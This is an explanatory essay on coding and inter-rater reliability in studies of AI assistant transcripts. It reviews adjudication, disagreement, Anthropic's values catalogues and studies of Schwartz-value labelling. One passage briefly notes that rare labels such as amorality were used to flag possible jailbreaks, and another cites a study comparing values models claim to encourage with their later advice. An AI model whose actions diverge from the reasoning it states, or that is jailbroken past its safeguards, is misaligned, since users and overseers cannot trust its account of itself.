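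Parikh reports agreement before and after adjudication. Each AI model in the study faced a user who kept pressing for something, such as a doctor's note to cover a sick day they had not taken. Coders recorded whether the model held its position, and used 17 further codes for its manner, such as warning the user or naming the user's feelings. Parikh, who wrote the codebook, and two student assistants independently coded the model's manner in 50 transcripts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46.

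Parikh then reviewed all three sets of labels against the votes of the six LLM coders, using one set of written rules. He accepted 113 marks and rejected 73, and alpha rose to 0.79. He acknowledges that this rise "largely measures the consistency of one person's rulings". The LLM coders also influenced the result, because at least three of them had proposed 112 of the 113 marks he accepted.

A comparison with a second human coder suggests that Parikh's rulings did more than copy the LLM coders. He adjudicated his own labels before the second person began coding, and that person never saw the LLM labels. Adjudication raised his kappa with the second coder from 0.33 to 0.83 on the code for empathy and from 0.26 to 0.80 on the code for warnings. He had apparently overlooked many cases that the second coder saw. Adjudication added most to these two codes, so the results don't show that his other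 rulings were equally good.

*Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) used a model to settle disagreements between coders and had people review its decisions. Almost all of the study's 200 participants discussed a proposed street redesign with two chatbots. Two versions of Claude coded the text sentence by sentence, and a third LLM used the codebook to settle their disagreements. Two of the researchers then separately confirmed or corrected each resulting label. If both rejected the LLM's label and agreed on another, their label replaced it. A person settled the remaining disagreements.

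The human review matters most where the first two models made the same mistake, because those labels were never sent to the adjudicating model. But the reviewers could see the proposed labels. For participants' written proposals to the city, kappa between the reviewer and the adjudicated LLM labels ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across themes, which Hausladen and colleagues describe as a measure of verification, not of independent double-coding.

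### Keeping the disagreement as data

A team can also keep every coder's label and report how the labels are distributed. Suppose five coders judge whether replies from two assistants respect the user's autonomy, with 100 replies from each assistant. All five coders say yes to every reply from the first assistant, but only three of the five say yes to each reply from the second. A majority vote gives both assistants 100%, which hides the disagreement about the second. The average share of yes labels shows it, at 100% for the first assistant and 60% for the second.

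Recording only a single label can also hide a pattern in who dissents. If the dissenters are always the two oldest coders, for example, the team has learned something about how different readers understand the assistant. McDonald and colleagues warn that rigid expectations of reliability can marginalise some perspectives, and they suggest describing the data that caused disagreement.

Some uses still need a yes-or-no answer, such as when a company has to decide whether to send a message about self-harm to a crisis team. Anyone who has kept each coder's label can set a different threshold for each use. They might act on one yes out of five for self-harm, where a missed case is worse than a false alarm, but require four out of five for a published count. Nobody can recover the original votes from a single final label, so it makes sense to keep them even if the main analysis uses only one label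 per reply.

Distributions have drawbacks too. With five coders, the share of yes labels for one reply is a very rough estimate of how readers would respond. If the true share is 60%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points. Averages over many replies are steadier, although they still depend on the choice of coders. A distribution also doesn't show whether a minority label came from a thoughtful reading or a missed sentence, so the team should correct mistakes before treating the remaining disagreement as informative.

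### The interpretive objection

Some researchers reject agreement statistics for their kind of work. Thematic analysis is a search for patterns of meaning across a set of texts. Some versions use codebooks and independent coders, but in the reflexive version, which the psychologists Braun and Clarke introduced in 2006, the researcher's own perspective is part of the method. Braun and Clarke describe a journal reviewer who wanted them to explain how they had "attempted to avoid bias", and they object to the assumptions behind the request. According to a University of Auckland checklist for reviewers, consensus coding or reliability measures in a study that claims to be reflexive may be a sign of confusion about the method.

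Suppose Ruth reads all 2,000 replies and, by comparing them, concludes that assistants return decisions to users mainly when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. No single sentence in the replies contains this theme. If Owen learned to mark it in 50 replies, a high kappa would show that he had learned to apply the theme as Ruth does, but not that her interpretation was a good one. Pressure to reach a high kappa could lead her to replace the theme with something easier to spot, such as the phrase "it's up to you".

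Interpretive researchers who work without a second coder have other checks, which help answer the objection that readers can't tell an insight from a whim. McDonald and colleagues mention taking findings back to participants, comparing several sources of data and being open about the researcher's own position. Taking findings back to participants works less well for AI transcripts. Ruth can ask users what they made of a reply, but if she asks the assistant what it meant, she will have to interpret that answer too.

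Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use technology, work in both traditions. McDonald and colleagues examined qualitative papers published at two of the field's main conferences between 2016 and 2018. Of the 251 papers that described their analysis, 139 (55.4%) described some way of reaching agreement, but only 32 (12.7%) reported a measure of reliability. Papers that mentioned a codebook reported a measure more often (10 of 27).

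McDonald and colleagues advise against demanding a reliability coefficient when codes are only a step towards themes, when the analysis depends on one researcher's long experience of a setting, or when participants interpret their own data. They recommend considering one when coders divide up the data, apply predetermined codes or want others to be able to repeat the work. They see "a strong argument" for measuring reliability when findings depend on frequency counts.

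Researchers' reasons for not measuring inter-rater reliability vary in quality. One paper said that its participants' sentences were short and easy to interpret, a claim that a small double-coded sample could have tested. Another said that the same code could apply to different sections of an interview, but this is a problem of choosing units. Zimmerman, Olsho and colleagues (2024) give a better reason in *Expert covariational reasoning resources in physics graphing tasks*. They wanted to generate hypotheses about how physicists reason, and thought that discussion between researchers suited this aim better. Two coders agreed on 74% of codes in their first round, discussed the rest and updated the codebook. The paper's main result is a set of five "reasoning devices" and three "modeling modes", offered as a hypothesis. Quotations can show that someone used such a device, regardless of how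 often another coder would have found it.

### When an interpretive study reports frequencies

The objection is much weaker once a study reports how often something occurs. "Assistants sometimes return a decision to the user as a way of warning them" is an interpretation that Ruth can support with examples. "Assistants respect autonomy in 30% of replies" is a measurement, and Owen's figure for the same replies was 25%. Ruth could limit her claim to having found respect for autonomy in 60 of 200 replies, which would be honest but would describe her reading rather than the assistant. Words such as "most" and "rarely" raise the same problem, but it is harder to notice.

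Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, make both kinds of claim. They observed 16 people correcting database queries, mostly with ChatGPT's help. Two coders independently labelled every session transcript and settled all disagreements by discussion. The researchers did not calculate reliability, citing guidance that doing so is rarely necessary when codes come from the data. That defence is reasonable for their themes, such as the different roles participants gave the model.

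They also report that nearly three quarters of participants' prompts asked for help with understanding or limited progress, rather than for the model to find or fix the error. This figure comes from separate labels for 136 prompts. Two LLMs recommended keeping or changing each label, and the first author made the final decisions, revising five of these labels. Another coder might draw a different line between checking a user's approach and doing part of the debugging, and moving ten prompts across that line would change the result by about seven percentage points. The reason for skipping a reliability measure for the themes doesn't apply to this percentage. Ma and colleagues report that 67% of students' prompts to an AI tutor asked for debugging help, but they had first double-coded a sample of those prompts.

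McDonald and colleagues measured reliability when they selected papers, with a kappa of 0.85, but not when they counted the practices those papers described, because they were only coding whether each practice was present or absent. This reason is convincing for whether a paper reports a kappa. It is less convincing for whether a paper describes reaching agreement, since authors can say that they "discussed" codes without saying that they settled anything. McDonald and colleagues' broader advice that binary coding probably needs only one coder is also doubtful, since Ruth and Owen disagreed in 15% of replies about respect for autonomy, which is a yes-or-no code.

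Researchers still combine the two traditions awkwardly. McDonald and Seberger (2026), in *Performing Rigor*, analysed 919 publications that cite the 2019 guidelines and found recurring cases that paired interpretive aims with expectations about coding and agreement. They want researchers to show how they reached their understanding rather than rely on "pseudo-quantitative coding practices". Ruth can follow that advice for her theme about costly decisions. If she also wants to report how often assistants return such decisions, she should define that behaviour in a codebook entry and have Owen independently code a fresh sample.

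## How were the values in real Claude conversations catalogued?

For *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues at Anthropic studied which values Claude expresses in ordinary use. Ruth and Owen could draft their codebook after reading 100 replies, but this study needed far more text than people could read, and Anthropic's privacy rules also kept people from reading it. The team therefore had language models read the conversations, create the codes and sort them into groups.

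### Choosing the conversations

The study began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, dated 18 to 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the assistant in 91% of them. Many conversations leave little room for values, so a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked out those in which the assistant had to make subjective judgements. Its prompt described four levels:

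| Level | Description | Example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purely objective | "What's the capital of France?" |
| 2 | Mostly objective | "Explain how photosynthesis works" |
| 3 | Mostly subjective | "Plan a 2-week Italy itinerary" |
| 4 | Purely subjective | "Should I change careers?" |

Huang and colleagues kept levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44.0% of the sample. Every percentage in the catalogue refers only to these conversations. The filter still let through some routine work. When the researchers tried their prompts on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the filter passed one in which a user wanted shorter product titles for plastic chillies and fake desserts.

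### Extracting the values

In a second prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a whole conversation and had to identify the values the assistant expressed or demonstrated. Its instructions were to look for places where the assistant helped the user achieve something the user valued, made its own choices about framing, raised considerations the user had not mentioned, or redirected a request. The model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, then listed values of one to four words each, or wrote "none".

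The prompt contained no list of codes, so the coding was inductive. Each conversation was coded as a whole and could receive several labels. The system then removed labels that occurred in only one or a few conversations, to protect privacy. That left 3,307 AI values, and only 1.4% of conversations had none. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Three quarters of the values occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

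A missing label means less here than it does in Ruth and Owen's tables. When Owen leaves a reply unmarked for autonomy, he has considered the code and rejected it, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled values without a list of codes. Claude was surely not unhelpful in the 76.6% of conversations without the label "helpfulness". Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably recorded a more specific value instead.

The results also depend on how the prompt defines expressing a value. The prompt for users' values covered only those stated outright. It yielded 2,483 values, and none in 54.9% of conversations. Because this rule was stricter, the lower count doesn't show that people express fewer values than Claude does. A variant of the AI prompt applied a similar rule to the assistant. In another WildChat conversation, a user wants confirmation that Islam forbids currency trading, and the assistant keeps referring them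 to scholars. The main prompt returned epistemic humility, deference to expertise, religious respect and neutrality, while the stricter variant returned only the first two.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose one of seven labels for how the assistant treated the user's values:

| Response type | What the assistant does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | Reinforces the user's values and builds on them | 28.2% |
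| Mild support | Works within them | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | Recognises them without supporting or opposing them | 9.6% |
| Reframing | Accepts the concern but takes it in another direction | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | Subtly introduces other values | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | Opposes the user's values or refuses the request | 3.0% |
| No values | Has no clear user values to respond to | 35.7% (by subtraction) |

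According to these labels, users expressed values in 64.3% of conversations, and Claude supported them in about two thirds of those. But the prompt for users' values found any in only 45.1% of conversations. The response-type prompt also counted values that a user "strongly implies", which may explain the gap. Even so, in at least 19% of conversations, or about 59,000, the response-type prompt classified Claude's response to values that the prompt for users' values had not found.

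### From 3,307 labels to five groups

Huang and colleagues arranged the labels in a hierarchy by clustering, which groups items by similarity:

1. An embedding model turns each label into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Labels with similar meanings end up close together.
2. An algorithm called k-means divides the map into neighbourhoods. It starts with a fixed number of centres, assigns each label to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its labels, and repeats until the labels stop changing neighbourhood.
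3. A language model proposes broader groups for each neighbourhood, taking into account labels just outside it, and merges proposals that overlap.
4. Each label goes to the group that fits it best, with some randomisation so that the order of the options doesn't influence the choice.
5. The model rewrites each group's name and description to match what the group now contains.

The procedure then repeats with the groups in place of the labels. The researchers asked for four levels with five groups at the top. Their formula shrinks the list by the same factor at each step, (5/3,307)^(1/3) = 0.115, which gives targets of about 380 groups and then 44. They got 266 and 26, presumably because step 3 merged many proposals. Finally, they reviewed every group by hand and rewrote unclear, wordy or inaccurate names and descriptions.

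| Top group | What it covers | Share of value expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | Effective work, quality, use of resources | 31.4% |
| Epistemic | Gaining, organising and checking knowledge | 22.2% |
| Social | Relationships, community, respectful dealings | 21.4% |
| Protective | Safety, security, ethical treatment | 13.9% |
| Personal | Growth, self-expression, wellbeing | 11.1% |

The researchers chose to use five groups, so the number is not evidence that Claude's values fall into five natural kinds. Each group's share also depends on where a few common labels were placed. Transparency appears in 17.4% of conversations, which average 4.0 values each, so it makes up about 4.4% of all value expressions. It could reasonably count as epistemic, social or protective, and the epistemic and social groups' shares differ by only 0.8 percentage points.

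A reader also can't convert these shares into shares of conversations, because a conversation with four practical values adds as much to the practical group as four conversations with one each.

A label also loses its context in a cluster. Users most often expressed authenticity while asking for marketing content, fiction or material to advance their careers. The description of the personal group mentions authenticity without that context, so a reader could read it as people trying to be true to themselves.

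### Linking values to tasks

To find out when Claude expresses a value, Huang and colleagues compared how often it occurred in each kind of task with how often it would occur if values and tasks were unrelated. They measured the difference with an adjusted residual:

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p_value) × (1 − p_task))

O is the observed count, E is the expected count, and p_value and p_task are the value's and the task's shares of all observations. Residuals above 4.33 counted as significant after correction for the large number of comparisons. Healthy boundaries appeared more often than expected in relationship advice, as did historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events and human agency in conversations about the ethics of technology.

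The residual is a good test of whether an association exists, but a larger residual doesn't always mean a stronger association, because residuals also grow with the number of conversations. Suppose a value occurs in 2% of all conversations and 4% of those about a certain task. The residual is about 4.5 if the task has 1,000 conversations and about 14.5 if it has 10,000, although the value is twice as common as usual in both cases. Huang and colleagues nevertheless use residuals to rank associations by strength, calling the link between historical accuracy and controversial events (24.55) stronger than the one between creative collaboration and science fiction (20.73).

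They also measured how often Claude expressed the same value as the user. The privacy system released totals for only two features at a time, so this required a new sample of 1.5 million conversations, of which 641,900 were subjective. Where the user expressed a value, Claude mirrored one in 20.1% of conversations where it was supportive, 15.3% of those where it reframed the user's values, and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. Some of these matches may result from the coding method, because the same model labeled both sides of each conversation and could easily have used the same word for both.

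### What the reviewers checked

Six reviewers checked samples of the output. They used conversations that users had submitted to Anthropic as feedback.

| Output | Conversations | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: subjective or objective | 90 | 97.8% ± 3.6% |
| Filter: exact level | 90 | 94.4% ± 5.0% |
| AI values | 80 | 98.8% ± 3.3% |
| AI values stated outright | 80 | 98.8% ± 3.3% |
| Users' values | 80 | 93.8% ± 5.6% |
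| Response type | 80 | 90.0% ± 6.7% |

The 98.8% for AI values means that reviewers accepted the output for 79 of 80 conversations. Adding the 95% margin of error to that figure gives an upper limit above 100%. The margins match half the width of a Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that is not centred on the observed share. The Wilson interval is about 93% to just under 100% for AI values, and about 82% to 95% for response type, where reviewers accepted 72 of 80.

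These are acceptance rates. The reviewers thought about which values they would have named, then judged whether the model's list covered them and whether its reasoning read too much or too little into the conversation. Ruth and Owen's autonomy labels were a harder test, because neither saw the other's answer. If one run of the model labelled the repair-shop reply "personal agency, prudence" and another labelled it "respect for choice, realism", Ruth would probably accept both, and acceptance would then be 100% even though the two runs had no label in common.

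Some labels are also easy to accept because, like "helpfulness", "clarity" and "professionalism", they suit most of what an assistant writes. The researchers could have tested for this by occasionally showing reviewers the labels from a different conversation. If reviewers had accepted 60% of those, the 98.8% would be much less impressive.

Huang and colleagues did no inter-rater reliability testing, which they list as a limitation, so we don't know whether a second run, a different model or a person working alone would give a conversation the same labels. The feedback sample may not represent ordinary conversations, since people who send feedback may have had an unusually good or bad experience. The coder was also a Claude model reading Claude's conversations, which the researchers acknowledge may make it more inclined to find helpfulness.

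The check is even less informative about individual values. Eighty conversations with four values each contain about 320 labels, so reviewers could have seen at most a tenth of the catalogue. They almost certainly saw none of the rare, undesirable values, such as dominance and amorality, most of which occurred about 0.01% of the time. Huang and colleagues used these values to find possible jailbreaks, where users get round a model's safeguards, and passed the cases to Anthropic's safety teams. Publishing a count of amoral replies would require more reliable labels than finding possible jailbreaks does.

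Huang and colleagues describe only one check on the groups, their own editing. They could also have asked two people to sort a few hundred labels into the five top groups independently, or rerun the clustering to see which labels changed groups.

### Where the reviewers had trouble

Assistants are supposed to be helpful, so the reviewers struggled to separate ordinary helpfulness from effort that went beyond it. Huang and colleagues considered leaving out such baseline values but kept them because they make up a large part of what Claude expresses. This is reasonable for a catalogue, but it puts helpfulness and professionalism at the top of the list, which mostly confirms that Claude is an assistant. A codebook could reserve "helpfulness" for help the user didn't ask for.

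The same problem, along with mixed signals within a conversation, made it hard to tell mild support from strong support. Response type had the lowest acceptance rate. The combined figure of 42.7% for support is probably more dependable than the split into 28.2% and 14.5%.

The reviewers also had to decide whose values appear in text that Claude writes on request. If a user asks for a prayer, religious devotion shapes the reply, so it fits the study's definition of an AI value, but Claude can write a prayer without endorsing it. Ruth and Owen's codebook excludes text drafted for the user to send to someone else. The main extraction prompt had no such rule, although the variant for stated values did. Reviewers found this confusion worse with marketing content than with fiction. They also found that the model often applied the label "strong support" when Claude had only written persuasive text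 on request. The 28.2% for strong support is therefore probably too high, but nobody has measured by how much.

Huang and colleagues published a revised version at the COLM 2025 conference. The counts, shares and checks are the same, and there is still no reliability test. They cut the table of common values from ten to five and moved the formula for residuals to an appendix. They had first claimed richer insights than static evaluations, which give models fixed questions, but now say that their approach complements them. They also made another claim firmer without new evidence, by dropping "seem" from the statement that all of Schwartz's values "seem to have an equivalent" in the catalogue.

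### From a catalogue to four axes

Anthropic returned to the catalogue in July 2026 with *Claude’s values across models and languages*, which compares three newer models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, across the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The researchers manually merged labels with similar meanings, which reduced 3,307 values to 339. The original catalogue had listed technical competence, technical excellence and technical precision as three values, for example, so its total was closer to a count of wordings than of distinct values. The researchers apparently did not use the 266 automatic groups, although that would have given them a list of similar length.

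Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each of 309,815 conversations, which The Decoder dates to two weeks in May 2026. This took about 105 million judgements. Because Claude had to decide on every value, missing labels were no longer ambiguous, as they had been earlier. The sample contained about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language, so Dutch had as much weight as English. This suits comparisons between languages, but the totals no longer describe typical use.

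The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together and summarised the patterns as four axes:

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth or rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
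| Candor or execution | Honesty, transparency | Results orientation, optimization |

These axes cut across the five groups of 2025, and some values, such as transparency, contribute to more than one axis. The axes capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values across conversations. Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the user's values, so that a model wouldn't look cautious just because its users asked about riskier things.

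The differences between models were small. On average, Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for identical models.

Anthropic cites as evidence for the method that the profiles match what people already thought of the models. Users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more, and Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. This is modest support for the averages, because the comparison covers only three models and some of the impressions come from the company that trained them. The averages could also be right even if many individual labels are wrong.

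The language results need a stricter check. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic describes that warmth partly in terms of polite language. If polite phrases are standard in a language, a coder that counts them as warmth will find more warmth in that language, even if native speakers would consider the reply neutral. Native speakers could test this by independently coding a sample in each language. Anthropic suggests that the differences between languages might leave two people who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and Russian with different impressions of it.

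### When outsiders wrote the questions

The month after that study, Anthropic reported on a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations from April and May 2026. They used Anthropic Insights, which was called Clio when it was used for the 2025 catalogue. Researchers write questions, Claude answers them for every conversation, and the system returns only totals and descriptions of clusters. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations.

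| Group | Material | What it categorised | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | Claude.ai | Kinds of work, people's roles, friction | People delegated consequential tasks in over half of conversations |
| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | Claude.ai | Users' feelings and Claude's behaviour | Warmth from Claude went together with more positive users |
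| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | Claude Code, a programming tool | Time saved on tasks | Newer models seemed to save more time |

METR checked Claude's estimates of how long tasks take against times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. For most questions, nobody could check the answers on the real data, because nobody could read the conversations. The groups therefore tried their questions first on WildChat, whose conversations they could read. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model.

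Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how to interpret such results, and much of its advice applies to the 2025 catalogue. A model that has to answer a question about every conversation will produce an answer even when there is little evidence. Asked about users' attitudes to running, it might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sedentary activities. The 2025 extraction prompt did allow "none", but the model gave that answer for only 1.4% of conversations. This could mean that nearly all subjective conversations express values, or that the model seldom answers "none" even when it should.

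According to the appendix, two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so differences in cluster size may be random. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters only to show what each category contains. The 2026 values study similarly replaced free labels with a list of 339. The appendix also states that the system's published accuracy figures come from questions about topics. In that original work, nobody had validated the system for judging a model's behaviour, so those figures can't support a claim about expressed values.

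### Using the catalogue in another study

Huang and colleagues released the hierarchy and the frequency of each value, but the conversations remain private.

Suppose Ruth and Owen want to replace "respect for the user's autonomy" with a code from the catalogue. They would find personal autonomy, user autonomy, personal agency and human agency, as well as separate labels for patients, learners and teams. They would have to decide which to merge, as Anthropic did when it reduced the list to 339, and write the inclusion and exclusion rules that a label of one to four words lacks. They couldn't add up the published frequencies to estimate how common the merged code is, because one conversation may have several of the labels. They would also have no inter-rater agreement figures to start from.

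The catalogue also covers only Claude. To compare models from different companies, Anthropic counted the values in their responses to invented scenarios that force a trade-off. Claude models consistently prioritised ethical responsibility more than other models. Every model received the same scenarios, so differences in what users ask did not affect the comparison. But Anthropic used the scenarios on which the models' responses varied most, so the counts don't measure how often any model expresses a value in ordinary use.

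## How well do people agree on values and kinds of reasoning?

Reviewers who check a model's value labels tend to accept them. Anthropic's reviewers accepted the labels for 79 of 80 Claude conversations. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to sort judgements about short situations into Schwartz's ten values, and psychologists agreed with 95% of the 3,000 results they checked. People who choose labels without seeing anyone else's agree much less often. Even then, one agreement figure can look mediocre while another for the same labels looks excellent.

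### Two figures from one set of labels

Chetvergov and colleagues studied whether language models can recognise values in text. They began with 70,649 Russian texts, many of them online messages about sensitive topics. Two models labelled 43,165 of these and chose the same value for 14,516, about a third. For each of Schwartz's ten values, the researchers kept 100 of the texts with the highest scores and used the value both models had chosen as the reference label.

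Twelve people then coded the 1,000 texts, two to each text. Every coder had to choose one value and worked alone. The published percentages give these counts:

| The two coders' choices | Texts |
|---|---|
| Both chose the reference label | 611 |
| One chose the reference label and the other did not | 339 |
| Both chose the same other value | 13 |
| They chose different values, neither of them the reference label | 37 |

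The coders agreed on 611 + 13 = 624 texts, or 62.4%. Chance agreement among ten equally common values is only about 10%, so kappa is not much lower, at 0.582. At least one coder supported the reference label for 611 + 339 = 950 texts, or 95.0%. This figure is much higher because it includes 339 texts on which the coders disagreed.

The 95% also overstates how well coders agreed with the reference labels. Individual coders chose the reference label 78.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.756. If two coders do this independently, both will choose it for 0.781² = 61% of texts, and at least one will choose it for 1 − 0.219² = 95%. The observed results were almost exactly the same, so the 95% adds no information beyond the 78.1%. With three coders per text, the figure would have been about 99%, even if the labels were no better.

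The 62.4% figure matters to a researcher who plans to have one person label each text, because it estimates how often a different person would have given the same label. Agreement would probably be lower on less carefully selected texts.

### Which values do models confuse?

Chetvergov and colleagues also gave 20 language models the 1,000 texts and the names of the ten values, without definitions, and asked each model to rank the three values that best fitted each text. The first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time on average, and the top three included it 89.2% of the time.

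Of the models' 6,153 wrong first choices, 50.9% were neighbours of the reference value on Schwartz's circle, compared with 24.4% expected by chance. Models chose the opposite value in 6.4% of errors, compared with 10.8% expected by chance. The researchers estimated chance by reshuffling each model's wrong labels while keeping the number of times it had wrongly used each value.

Some neighbours were easy to confuse in both directions, but others were confused almost entirely in one:

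| Reference value | Value the models chose instead | How often | How often in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Universalism is about the welfare of everyone, while benevolence is about people close to oneself. The researchers examined 62 texts on which at least half the models had made the same error, out of six common ones. In 23 of them, models had mistaken universalism for benevolence, usually by reading concern for everyone as care between individuals. For example, a model might read a demand for equal access to medical treatment as a story about kindness to the sick. The word itself may be part of the problem, since benevolence can mean kindness to anyone in everyday use and the models had no definition that ruled this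 out.

Such one-way errors distort totals. Universalism was the reference label for 10% of the texts, but the models chose it only 5.8% of the time. The error rate varies widely between models, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a coding model, labelled universalism as benevolence in 80% of cases. The same eight confusions stood out in the 611 texts where both people had confirmed the reference label, so bad reference labels don't explain them. Chetvergov and colleagues don't break down human disagreements this way, but they have released the human labels, so others could check whether people also confuse neighbouring values.

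### Arguments and interviews

Much of the earlier work on coding values used arguments written by people. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) lists 54 values, mostly from Schwartz's later work, and presents a dataset of 5,270 coded arguments, Webis-ArgValues-22. Three crowdworkers coded each argument. They imagined asking the arguer "Why is that good?" and judged whether each of the 54 values could be the answer.

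Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.49 across the values. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of judging 54 values at once, and they noticed that coders sometimes confused values despite the descriptions. Coders spent an average of two minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per value. The average alpha weights rare and common values equally. The value "being just" applied to 25% of the American arguments, which make up most of the set, and "being neat and tidy" applied to 0.2%.

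Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, expanded the collection to 9,324 arguments for ValueEval, a competition to detect values automatically. They describe the coding in detail but give no agreement coefficient. They combined the three coders' answers with MACE, a program that gives more weight to coders it estimates to be reliable, as the Dawid-Skene method does. They then checked 727 arguments, including those for which MACE's output was almost evenly split, and corrected labels where necessary. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) uses the original 5,270 arguments to identify those on which coders are likely to disagree.

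Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than crowdworkers do. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) studied 12 two-hour interviews in which people in China discussed their hopes, anxieties and families. Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, read the translated transcripts and chose the most prominent values from a list of 58. The researchers mapped those choices to Schwartz's ten values and used a majority vote to find the top three for each interview. Agreement among the experts, measured by alpha, was 0.389.

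They also compared each expert's choices with the combined choices of the other five. The average F1 score, which for two lists of three is the share of values in common, was 58%, so an expert shared on average about 1.75 of three values with the rest of the group. Two random lists of three from ten values would share 0.9 on average. The experts did better than chance, but two of them could easily have given different accounts of what mattered to the same person. With only 12 interviews, the alpha is also very uncertain.

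The best of the four language models in this study, a version of Qwen3, came close to the experts, with an F1 score of 57%. It was much worse than the experts at ranking the values, scoring 37% to their 52% on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. All four models chose security more often than the experts did.

### Values in AI replies

Two studies from 2026 applied Schwartz's ten values to text from AI models, with very different results. The first, *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), collected models' short answers to dilemmas. The same team ran the Russian study, but here the coders could mark any number of values. Three of the coders judged 200 answers and agreed on 73.8% of their judgements about whether a value was present, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.415.

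Percent agreement was higher in *STONIC* than in the Russian study, but kappa was lower because yes-or-no answers match by chance more often. Calculated from the published figures, chance agreement was about 0.55 in *STONIC* and 0.10 in the Russian study.

When the *STONIC* coders had to distinguish four states for each value, instead of present or absent, agreement fell only slightly, to 71.8%, and kappa to 0.403. Most of their disagreement was therefore about whether a value was present.

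Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, report much better agreement. They compared the values that models said they would encourage with the values in the models' later advice. Two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.748 on whether a value was present, and 0.808 when they also recorded whether the text encouraged the value, discouraged it or treated it neutrally. The extra distinction can't have increased percent agreement, because coders who agree on how the text treats a value already agree that it is present. Kappa must have risen because the distinction reduced the agreement expected by chance.

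The advice may have been unusually easy to code. Rakshit and colleagues gave the models definitions of the ten values before asking for advice. A model that has just read a definition of security may repeat some of its wording, which would help a coder using the same definition. The models in *STONIC* answered the dilemma without a list of options. If the two coders labelled the models' advice, as seems likely, then 0.748 is a poor guide to how well coders would agree on ordinary conversations, where nobody gives the assistant a list of values first.

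### Moral justifications

The boundaries between moral reasons can be just as hard to draw. Samway and colleagues' codes for trolley problems include consequentialist reasons, such as saving the most lives or the most years of life, and deontological ones, such as treating people equally, obeying the law and saving the vulnerable. Suppose a model saves a child instead of an old man. The reason is years of life if the model writes that the child has her whole life ahead of her, and vulnerability if it writes that she can't protect herself. But if it writes only that children should come first, the coder has to guess the reason, and that guess determines whether the model counts as consequentialist or deontological.

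The LLM coder in that study could assign more than one code to a text, but we can't tell from its labels how often two people would have agreed.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) examines the values that models use to justify blame. Three models debated 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. An LLM coder, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each explanation with up to five values. The researchers told it to include only values that helped determine who was at fault, and to ignore those a model expressed while responding to the other debaters.

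The 48 codes came from the second level of the Claude catalogue. The two researchers and three LLMs first judged which values were moral, and kept the 110 that at least four of the five selected. After a trial on 100 disputes, the researchers removed values that overlapped or didn't fit the material, and merged others that tended to occur together.

One of the researchers then coded 100 explanations. The average Jaccard overlap between this person's labels and the LLM coder's was 0.53, which falls between the overlap of two sets of five values that share three (0.43) and two that share four (0.67). Gemini's labels from two runs had an overlap of only 0.64, and the overlap between Gemini's labels and GPT-5's was 0.55. For comparison, when two debaters disagreed about who was to blame in the same dispute, the overlap between their explanations was about 0.3. Only one person coded the explanations,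 so the study did not measure agreement between people.

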